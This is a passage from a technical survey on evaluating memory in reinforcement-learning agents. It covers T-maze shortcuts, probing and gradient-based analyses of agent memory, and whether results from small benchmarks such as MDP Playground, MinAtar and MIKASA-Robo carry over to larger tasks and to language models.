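A success needs checking too, because an agent in the two-cell-wide corridor described earlier could store the cue in its position or its timing.

An agent can score well in a T-maze, a test of memory, even if each of its actions depends only on the current observation. Suppose the corridor is ten steps long and the designer adds a step counter to the observation. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and the correct turn adds 1. After a left cue, the agent wastes one step by bumping into a wall. After a right cue, it sets off at once. At the junction, the counter shows 11 after a left cue and 10 after a right cue, so the agent can choose the correct turn from the counter. It averages 0.895, compared with 0.90 for an agent with perfect memory.

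The obvious fix is to remove the counter. Randomizing the corridor's length helps less than it seems to, because the agent can waste more steps than the length varies by. The designer could instead make the agent fail if it wastes any step, as the schedule in the Passive T-Maze does, or move the agent along the corridor automatically, as Beck and colleagues did.

Agents do find shortcuts like this. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), a feed-forward agent with no memory learned to time intervals. It made the same sequence of movements after each start signal and used what it saw along the way to tell how much time had passed. The paper calls this "autostigmergy", after the way some animals coordinate by leaving traces in their surroundings.

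*Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) includes two tasks that could show whether an agent is using its position to store an answer. In one, the agent moves through a T-maze, experiences one of six intervals and turns according to whether it was long or short. In the other, two pulses mark the start and end of the interval, and after a delay the agent answers left or right. The second task has no space to move through, so the agent can't use its position to store the answer. If an agent passed only the maze task, a researcher should suspect that it was relying on its position.

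An agent can also avoid remembering by looking again. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates agents with unreliable memory in a T-maze where the cue is an object down a side passage. With perfect memory, the agent looked once and went straight to the goal. With a 40 per cent chance of losing its memory, it learned to look at the object for longer, and with a 70 per cent chance, it learned to go back and check. With no memory, it guessed without looking. A designer who wants to test retention should therefore show the cue only once or close the passage after the first visit.

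*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much an agent relies on its surroundings. It compares environments with and without useful features, such as a visible path. An agent externalises memory if it performs better with these features than agents of the same design, with the same or less capacity, perform without them. Suppose an agent with 8 units of memory scores 0.9 with the path, and the same design needs 20 units to score 0.9 without it. The path then replaces at most 12 units. All the paper's navigation experiments showed evidence of externalised memory, including one in which the path formed while the agent acted.

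A simpler check is to train an agent without memory. Rune T-Maze hides the agent's position, and turns before the junction have no effect, so the agent should have no way to record the cue outside its own memory. The memoryless agent succeeded between 41 and 51 per cent of the time on the five sets of runes, as expected from guessing. A score well above 50 per cent would have meant that the maze could be solved without memory.

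### Testing beyond the training range

New corridor lengths can expose a shortcut. The agent that relies on the step counter has learned to turn left when the count is 11. In an 11-step corridor, after every right cue it reaches the junction at a count of 11 and wrongly turns left.

An agent can fail at a new length even though it still remembers the cue. In the fading memory described earlier, which is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, only 0.12 of the cue is left after 20 steps, about a third of what is left after ten. The sign is still correct, but the layers that choose the action were never trained on such a weak signal and may respond to it incorrectly.

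Changing the number of corridors, unlike changing their length, tests whether an agent can keep replacing cues at a familiar pace. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* reports both tests. LSTM agents trained on several corridors of random length succeeded at all shorter lengths, whatever the number of corridors. Those trained on lengths up to 5 also had some success at length 10. Fast and Forgetful Memory, trained on corridors of one fixed length, could handle more or fewer corridors, but only at that length. Stable Hadamard Memory could handle fewer corridors but not more.

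GTrXL agents also mostly succeeded only on fewer corridors than they were trained on. In one case, though, agents trained on three corridors of random length succeeded 38 per cent of the time on five corridors of fixed length, compared with about 3 per cent for guessing. The standard error was 21 percentage points, so agents probably learned a rule that carries over to more corridors in only some of the training runs.

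Training with random lengths makes it harder for an agent to rely on one particular delay. If agents train at a single length, a researcher should test them at slightly shorter and longer ones before concluding that they have learned to remember a cue until they need it.

### Whether recurrent networks track the belief state

Researchers can also examine the agent's internal state directly. Lambrechts and colleagues compared it with the exact belief state in T-mazes, using five kinds of recurrent network trained with a recurrent version of DQN. They measured mutual information, which is how many bits one quantity reveals about another:

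I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) log₂ [p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b))]

The mutual information between the network's state h and the belief b is 0 if h reveals nothing about b, and 1 bit if h reveals only which of two equally likely cues the agent saw. Calculating it exactly for a neural network is impractical, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network to estimate a lower bound.

In a maze with a corridor of 50 steps, the agent can be in any of 51 positions with either of two cues, which makes 102 states. Under the best policy it visits them equally often, so the belief contains log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of 100 steps, the maximum was 7.66 bits and the best agents reached about 7.0.

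Return and mutual information with the belief rose together during training. At length 50 their correlation was 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the best return. The LSTM had trouble learning the maze and also had lower mutual information than the other networks.

This is good evidence that the networks track the state, but the total is weak evidence about whether they retain the cue. Position accounts for log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits, and the cue for only 1. A network that encoded its position perfectly but retained nothing about the cue would score 5.67 bits and still have to guess which way to turn, even though one that encoded only the cue, for a score of 1 bit, could turn correctly every time.

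Successful agents tracked their position so well because they were learning values, which depend on the distance to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.98, the reward of 4 is worth 1.46 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the junction. As Lambrechts and colleagues note, estimating values generally requires more information than choosing the best action.

In this maze the belief is always certain, so it can't show whether a network represents uncertainty. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore also used a T-maze in which the agent moved in a random direction 30 per cent of the time, and a mountain task where it saw only a noisy reading of its altitude. Information and return again rose together. In the hardest version of the mountain task, where the agent also didn't know which way it was facing, return increased sharply as information rose from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

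One experiment tested whether networks keep only relevant information by adding variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As a GRU trained, its state held less and less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. This continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. With four irrelevant variables, however, the state still held more information about them than about the maze, partly because there was more to know about them.

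All of this evidence is correlational. A better network might learn the task and track the belief without either causing the other. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest rewarding a network during training for tracking the belief, which would test whether better tracking improves the return.

### What an agent stores and what it uses

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as the current cue, from a weighted sum of an agent's internal numbers. Researchers train the probe on some episodes and test it on others, without changing the agent. Shchendrigin and colleagues used probes to study what ALER keeps in its LSTM and memory slots. They scored the probes so that guessing gives 0.5.

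Three agents trained on Endless T-Mazes with corridors of up to 10 steps were then run in corridors of 50. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.52 just before the agent wrote a new cue to its slots to 0.99 just after. It stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 along the corridor, so a single write was enough to store the cue and later writes didn't erase it.

The slots contained the cue, but a probe also found it in the LSTM's state, with an accuracy of 1.00. A probe of what the agent read from its slots at the junction had an accuracy of only 0.60, so the agent may have been relying on the LSTM to recall the cue.

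A probe could also recover the previous cue from the LSTM's state, with an accuracy of 0.98, although that cue no longer mattered. Shchendrigin and colleagues ruled out that the probe was inferring it from the current cue. An agent can therefore act on a new cue without erasing the old one.

A probe trained at length 20 could still decode the current cue from the LSTM's state at length 50, with an accuracy of 0.95. Its accuracy for the previous cue fell to 0.52, although a new probe trained at length 50 reached 0.98. The state therefore still contained the previous cue, but in a different form. When a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe wasn't trained to decode.

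To find out what an agent uses, a researcher has to change something and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. ALER's gate normally mixes the LSTM's state with what the agent reads from its slots. Shchendrigin and colleagues replaced the gate with fixed mixtures after training. The table gives success rates for 20 corridors of length 50 and for two sets of runes.

| What the action depends on | Endless T-Maze | Invert | RepeatPrev, SkipNext, Invert |
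|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM state only | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Equal mixture | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Slot contents only | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Removing the slot contents lowered success on all three tasks, so the agents used them, but the drop doesn't show that the slots supplied missing information. On Invert, a probe could read the correct turn from the LSTM's state every time, yet agents given only that state succeeded 83 per cent of the time. The layers that choose the action had trained on a mixture and probably responded wrongly to the unfamiliar input. With slot contents only, the agents did worse than guessing on both sets of runes, which also suggests the change disrupted their behaviour in general.

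A less disruptive test would replace the agent's memory with one from an episode that had the opposite cue. The input would then resemble inputs from training, and an agent that used the memory would turn the other way.

### Recall density and value smearing

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly an agent's value estimates depend on each past observation. They calculated the gradient of the estimates at step n with respect to every pixel the agent saw at step t, which is how much the estimates would change if that pixel changed slightly. The share for step t is

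δ(t) = Σₐ ‖∇ₒₜ Q(ŝₙ, a)‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∇ₒᵢ Q(ŝₙ, a)‖₁

Here ŝₙ is the memory model's summary at step n. The bars denote the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels, and i runs over all steps up to n. For example, if the totals for four steps are 1, 1, 2 and 6, their shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The recall density is the average share at each point in an episode, taken over many episodes. Since episodes differ in length, Wang and colleagues express time as a fraction of the episode.

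In a fully observable game, the latest image contains everything the agent needs, so earlier images should have almost no influence. Wang and colleagues found that earlier images had a substantial influence in every game and with every memory model they tested. Observations from the first two-thirds of an episode affected the value estimates at the end, even though the network had a connection that bypassed its memory. The researchers call this value smearing.

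The smearing also occurred with PPO and DQN. In one test on CartPole, Wang and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent had to predict only the immediate reward, and the smearing remained. They suggest that smearing may help explain why memory models often score worse with a full view, but they haven't shown that it is the cause.

### Whether gradient size measures memory

An agent can still remember a cue when its gradient with respect to that cue is small. The hand-built unit from the start of this section remembers its cue perfectly, but the gradient is almost zero after ten steps, so recall density would miss this memory almost entirely. Changing the cue from 1 to 0.99 makes no noticeable difference, but changing it to −1 moves the final state from 0.96 to −0.96 and reverses the turn.

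A large gradient doesn't prove that an agent uses a memory to choose its actions. An old observation might raise the estimated value of every action by the same amount, which leaves the choice unchanged. The gradient may also reflect changes that never happen in play, such as a wall turning a slightly different colour. Recall density gives only each observation's share of the gradient, so an old observation can have a large share even when all the gradients are tiny.

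Saturated units like the one above would hide the influence of old observations, so they can't explain why that influence looks too large. But sensitivity to changes that never occur in play could make value smearing look more harmful than it is. Recall density is therefore best used to find observations that may matter, which a researcher can then alter directly.

### What one noisy observation can do

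Wang and colleagues recorded episodes from trained agents, added noise to a single past image and ran the altered sequence through the network again. They then compared each action's estimated value with the average over all actions, which removes any change that affects every action equally.

In CartPole, one noisy image sometimes led an agent with an LRU to choose a different action 50 or even 100 steps later. Noise also affected later choices in agents trained with PPO and DQN.

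The fault might have been in the part of the network that interprets images, which had never seen such noise. To check, Wang and colleagues also shuffled the first few images of an episode without altering them. The agent could normally interpret each image, so only the order was unusual. The value estimates and preferred actions still changed, including a transformer's, so the memory itself must be sensitive to unusual histories.

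Noise does much less harm when an agent has trained with it. For example, the LRU gets near-perfect scores in NoisyPole, where noise is part of the game. Training with occasional corrupted images might therefore make agents more robust.

The experiment also doesn't show how much reward an agent would lose. If two actions are almost equally good, switching between them hardly matters, and in CartPole the agent can often correct a bad push at the next step. Measuring the loss would require adding the noisy image during live play and comparing the returns.

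## Whether results in small environments hold in larger ones

Researchers make two claims for small environments. One is that they work as unit tests, so an agent that fails a small memory task, for example, will also have trouble with a larger task that requires the same kind of memory. The other is that agents rank in the same order in small environments as in larger ones.

The claim that rankings hold in larger environments is much stronger than the unit-test claim. Suppose two agents can both remember a cue while moving along a corridor, one slightly more reliably than the other. The less reliable agent may still score higher in a video game because it interprets images better, which the corridor doesn't test. This is consistent with the unit-test claim, which applies only if the large task requires the capability. The unit-test claim doesn't cover agents that pass, since they may lack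 something else the large task requires.

### Adding the same difficulty to toy and large tasks

Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, built toy tasks with many separately adjustable difficulties, including these:

| Difficulty | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|
| Reward delay | how many steps late each reward arrives |
| Sequence length | how many states the agent must visit in the right order to earn a reward |
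| Reward density | the share of possible sequences that earn a reward |
| Noise | how often the agent lands in a random state, and how much rewards vary |
| Irrelevant features | extra variables that change but don't affect the reward |
| Representation | whether the agent sees each state as an image, which may be shifted, scaled, rotated or flipped |
| Time unit | how long each action lasts |
| Action range | how large an action can be |

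The discrete tasks have eight states, two of which end the episode. The other six can form 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 sequences of three different states, so at a reward density of 0.25, 30 of them earn a reward. In the continuous tasks, the agent moves an object to a target. A DQN run of 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, compared with four days of processor time for a run on Atari.

A researcher can set each difficulty independently, but the demands on the agent still overlap. For example, if the reward depends on the last three states and the agent sees only the current one, making the reward depend on more states also requires the agent to remember more.

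To check whether trends in the toy tasks recur in larger ones, Rajan and colleagues wrote code that adds some of the same difficulties to Atari games and MuJoCo robots. Delaying rewards made the Atari game Q*bert harder for DQN, as it had the toy tasks, although results in the large tasks were noisier. This is weak evidence that the trends carry over, because we would expect a delay to hurt performance almost anywhere.

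The time unit gives a better test of whether results carry over. In the continuous toy task, DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, did best when each action lasted an intermediate time. Rajan and colleagues then tuned the time unit for simulated robots and in some cases doubled the score obtained with the default. The choice mattered a great deal for HalfCheetah but less for two simpler robots. The toy task had therefore helped identify a setting worth tuning, even though experts had chosen the defaults, but it couldn't be used to predict the best value for each robot.

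The evidence that agents' rankings hold in larger environments is weaker. When the toy tasks showed states as altered images, DQN's performance fell more than that of Rainbow (an improved DQN) or A3C (a relative of A2C). Rainbow and A3C also usually beat DQN in large tasks. But with only three agents, a random ordering would put DQN last one time in three.

The strongest support for the unit-test claim comes from a bug in one version of a popular software library. In that version, Rainbow did badly on the image tasks while plain DQN did well. Rajan and colleagues switched off parts of Rainbow one at a time, found that its exploration component was broken, and then confirmed the fault in more complex environments. In another case, a DQN agent's score rose in proportion to the reward density, while other agents' scores did not, because the DQN agent never reduced its share of random actions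 during training.

Rajan and colleagues expect only high-level insights to transfer from the toy tasks to large ones, and they don't claim that the toy tasks can replace the large ones. They say the toy tasks probably can't detect many of the finer differences between agents. The continuous task also leaves out the way a robot's joints affect one another.

### Repeating an Atari study on small tasks

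Rainbow combines DQN with six additions, and its developers tested it on 57 Atari games. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) asked whether smaller tasks would have led to the same conclusions. One Atari run takes about five days on a graphics processor, so testing a single agent with five runs on each of 57 games takes 1,425 days. Obando-Ceron and Castro instead used four classic tasks, including CartPole and Mountain Car, and five MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. They added each component to DQN and removed each from Rainbow.

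As on Atari, the value of each component varied between tasks, but the agent with all six was the best overall.

Conclusions about single components were less reliable. One of the six, distributional learning, trains the agent to predict the whole range of possible returns instead of the average. It had helped on Atari, but adding it to DQN lowered performance on some small tasks, such as Acrobot and MinAtar's Freeway. On Lunar Lander, however, agents seemed to need it to do well.

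Newer methods also ranked differently on the small tasks than on Atari. A modification called Munchausen learning had produced a record-setting agent on Atari but made little difference on the classic tasks, so a researcher who used only those tasks might have abandoned it. Results also differed between the two groups of small tasks. Predicting returns by quantiles made Rainbow worse on the classic tasks but better on every MinAtar game except Freeway. Obando-Ceron and Castro suggest that quantile prediction may work better with networks that process images.

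One finding did carry over to Atari. DQN normally trains with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squaring them would. Squared error worked much better on all nine small tasks. Obando-Ceron and Castro then compared the two losses on 60 Atari games, using two optimisers. Squared error with the newer optimiser, Adam, was far better than the original combination of the Huber loss and RMSProp. The Huber loss tended to do better with RMSProp, however, so it was a reasonable choice when DQN was introduced.

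The small tasks were most useful here for finding an idea to test on Atari. Obando-Ceron and Castro also ran each agent 100 times on the classic tasks, because ten runs gave inconclusive results. That many runs would be impractical for most large tasks.

Scores on a few tasks can predict scores on many if the tasks are similar. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) found five Atari games that together predict an agent's median score on all 57 to within 10 per cent. This works because scores on many of the games are highly correlated. All five are full-sized games, though, so the result doesn't show that a small environment such as a corridor could predict the same median.

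Even within Atari, results on a single game can be a poor guide to how agents rank overall. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of eight agents on each game with their overall ranking. On 15 of the 57 games, at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents were in the opposite order.

### From mazes to robot arms

*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIKASA-Robo, a set of 32 tasks in which a simulated robot arm has to remember something. The tasks test memory for objects, places and sequences, and the capacity to remember several items at once. In RememberColor, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps. The cube disappears for five steps, and then three, five or nine cubes of different colours appear. The robot has to pick the one that matches the original cube.

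An agent without memory solved every task when it received the full state, including the hidden facts, so the tasks are physically possible. With camera images and frequent rewards, an LSTM agent trained with PPO did better than a memoryless one with three colours. With five and nine colours, both agents' success rates fell almost to zero.

The LSTM's failure can't come from forgetting alone. An agent that forgot the colour and picked a cube at random would still succeed 20 per cent of the time with five colours and 11 per cent with nine. An agent that scores close to zero is probably not completing a choice. The gap is only five steps, and Bakker's LSTMs could bridge far longer gaps in a T-maze.

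The full-state agent isn't a complete control, because it received a list of numbers instead of images. A successor to the original benchmark, *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), includes better controls, in which the cue stays visible, according to *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026), which extends the tests to mobile robots. The successor has 90 tasks and also lets researchers adjust how much the robot must remember and for how long.

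The results for agents that learn from demonstrations show how little a perfect T-maze score guarantees. ELMUR, the transformer that made the correct turn after a million steps, did well with three colours but no better than guessing with five:

| Agent | 3 colours | 5 colours | 9 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of cube | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| ELMUR | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
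| Diffusion Policy, no memory | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| OpenVLA, four actions at a time | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| OpenVLA, eight actions at a time | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The Decision Transformer had also solved T-mazes of the lengths it trained on, but it did much worse than guessing on RememberColor. Both agents can remember a cue, but this task also requires them to recognise colours in images, find the matching cube and move an arm to it.

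ELMUR's ranking did carry over from the T-maze to MIKASA-Robo. It handled longer T-mazes than the agents Cherepanov and colleagues compared it with, and it had the best success rate on 21 of 23 MIKASA-Robo tasks. Its success rate across all the MIKASA-Robo tasks was about 70 per cent higher than that of the best earlier method. The T-maze was therefore a reasonable guide to which agent would do better on MIKASA-Robo, though a very poor one to how well that agent would do.

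OpenVLA, a large model that controls robots from images and instructions, keeps no record of earlier steps. It still scored well above chance with three colours when it chose eight actions at a time, but the advantage disappeared with more colours. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest the model can plan most of a movement while the cue is still visible, which is another way to pass without memory.

π0.5, a similar model, did well on a real robot arm when everything stayed visible but failed when it had to remember something hidden for a long time.

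Memory built for robots does seem to help. *MemoryVLA* (2025) adds memory to a robot model and reports an average gain of 11.8 percentage points over the previous best on five MIKASA-Robo tasks. On one of these tasks, which requires touching the mug that hides a ball, the gain was 41 points. These figures come from the best of about 20 checkpoints, so they may be slightly too high.

### When two difficulties interact

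A large task usually combines several difficulties, and the benefit of solving one depends on how well the agent handles the others. Suppose an agent has to find a cue and later use it to choose between two doors. If it finds the cue in only 10 per cent of episodes, perfect memory raises its success rate from 50 to 55 per cent. If it always finds the cue, the same memory raises its success rate from 50 to 100 per cent. A test of memory alone can't show which of these gains to expect.

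In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) measured how memory interacts with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for observations unlike those already seen in the episode. They trained six agents, five of them with memory, on three small tasks, using PPO and ten seeds. Each agent trained with and without the bonus.

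In MysteryPath, the agent has to follow an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent can learn it by trial and error if it remembers its mistakes. MiniGrid-Memory is the object-matching task described earlier, with a smaller field of view so that the agent has to search for the first object. TinyReproduce involves no exploration: the agent sees ten symbols and must repeat them all in reverse order.

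The table gives success rates without and with the bonus. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet are newer models related to linear transformers, and Mamba-2 is a state-space model.

| Memory model | MysteryPath | MiniGrid-Memory | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.91 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
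| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.86 → 0.76 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| None | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

The five memory models do almost equally badly on MysteryPath without the exploration bonus, but with it RetNet and GatedDeltaNet do much better than the other three. Poor exploration had hidden this difference. In MiniGrid-Memory, the LSTM without the bonus does no better than guessing between two objects, which a researcher could easily mistake for poor memory. The bonus raises its success rate to 98 per cent, which shows that its memory was good enough but it had not learned to look for the cue.

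The rankings also reverse between tasks. With the bonus, RetNet succeeds about three times as often as the LSTM in MysteryPath, but it never succeeds in TinyReproduce, where the LSTM nearly always does. If rankings differ this much between small tasks, no single small task can predict the ranking in every larger one. Some of the difference may come from tuning, since all the models shared one set of learning settings.

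The effect of the bonus also depends on the reward. When Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 for every step off the path in MysteryPath, every agent without the bonus ended with a success rate of zero. The agents had learned to stay on squares they knew were safe, much like a DQN agent in deep sea. The bonus raised RetNet's success rate to 0.55.

When each step forward along the path instead earned a reward of 0.1, RetNet reached 0.75 without the bonus and only 0.61 with it. Frequent rewards help only if they teach the agent what it needs to remember. Rewarding the agent just as often for returning to squares it already knew lowered the success rates of all five memory models to 0.07 or less.

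Settings that seem unrelated can also interact. In the continuous toy task of Rajan and colleagues, the best action range was inversely proportional to the time unit. This makes sense if an action sets the object's velocity, because moving at speed 1 for 0.1 seconds covers the same distance as moving at speed 0.5 for 0.2 seconds. Tuning only one of the two settings would therefore give a result that holds only for the current value of the other.

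These experiments are themselves small, so researchers can study interactions in small environments by varying two difficulties together. This requires many more runs, because testing ten levels of one difficulty takes ten settings, while testing every combination with ten levels of another takes 100.

### Small problems that have become too easy

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field has moved from toy problems such as CartPole towards environments for language models and robots. Tao and colleagues write that most classic partially observable problems, including the Tiger problem, are too small to challenge modern neural networks. They make an exception for problems designed to scale up, such as RockSample.

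Designers usually respond by raising the difficulty parameter. This works for some agents in the Endless T-Maze. With random corridor lengths of two to five steps, Shchendrigin and colleagues report that Fast and Forgetful Memory succeeded 92 per cent of the time with one corridor, 43 per cent with three and 3 per cent with five. Adding corridors did not separate the LSTM, S5 and ALER, which had perfect scores at all three settings. The LSTM and ALER differed only when tested on corridors longer than those they had trained on. A designer may therefore have to try several parameters to find one that still distinguishes good agents.

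Raising a parameter can also change what a task tests, as in very long T-mazes. A longer corridor still doesn't require the agent to recognise an object or control an arm. A higher setting can keep a small task useful as a unit test, but it doesn't make the task's rankings more likely to hold for robots.

### Language models in small environments

A problem that is trivial for a trained network can still be hard for a language model that has not been trained on it. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 40 episodes of the Tiger problem. Each episode began with one free sound cue, which was correct 85 per cent of the time.

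When GPT-4o saw only the latest observation, it opened a door immediately in every episode without listening again. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time and averaged a return of −12. Asking it to keep a written description of its beliefs made no difference. When a separate program gave it the exact probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average, succeeded 95 per cent of the time and averaged a return of 3.06.

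The change in behaviour is clear, but the improvement in the score is less certain. The difference between 38 and 32 successes out of 40 episodes gives p = 0.09 by the calculation used earlier to compare agents. In a further 25 episodes with the exact probabilities, GPT-4o succeeded only 84 per cent of the time and averaged −9.23. Chattopadhayay and Halder also didn't test GPT-4o with the full history of sounds, so we don't know from this experiment whether it would have combined them correctly by itself.

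The comparison was repeated in a larger task, where the model had to work out which of six computers in a network were vulnerable, giving 64 possible hidden states instead of two. The exact probabilities no longer produced a clear advantage. The average return was −2.80 against −5.40, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. The benefit seen in the smallest task may be smaller in the larger one, or 40 episodes may have been too few to detect it.

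*Agentick* (2026) scores language models and trained agents on the same tasks. GPT-5 mini, with no extra training, scored 0.309 overall, close to the 0.287 of a PPO agent trained for two million steps. A small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 0.447 after training on examples. Despite their similar overall scores, GPT-5 mini and PPO had quite different strengths: GPT-5 mini did best at generalisation, and PPO did best at tasks with several agents.

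At the hardest level, three language models succeeded in at least 96 per cent of episodes on a tool-use task, but all three scored zero on five reasoning tasks, including colouring a graph and switching off a grid of lights. At least two of the three, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5, are small models from 2025, so newer and larger models may well do better.
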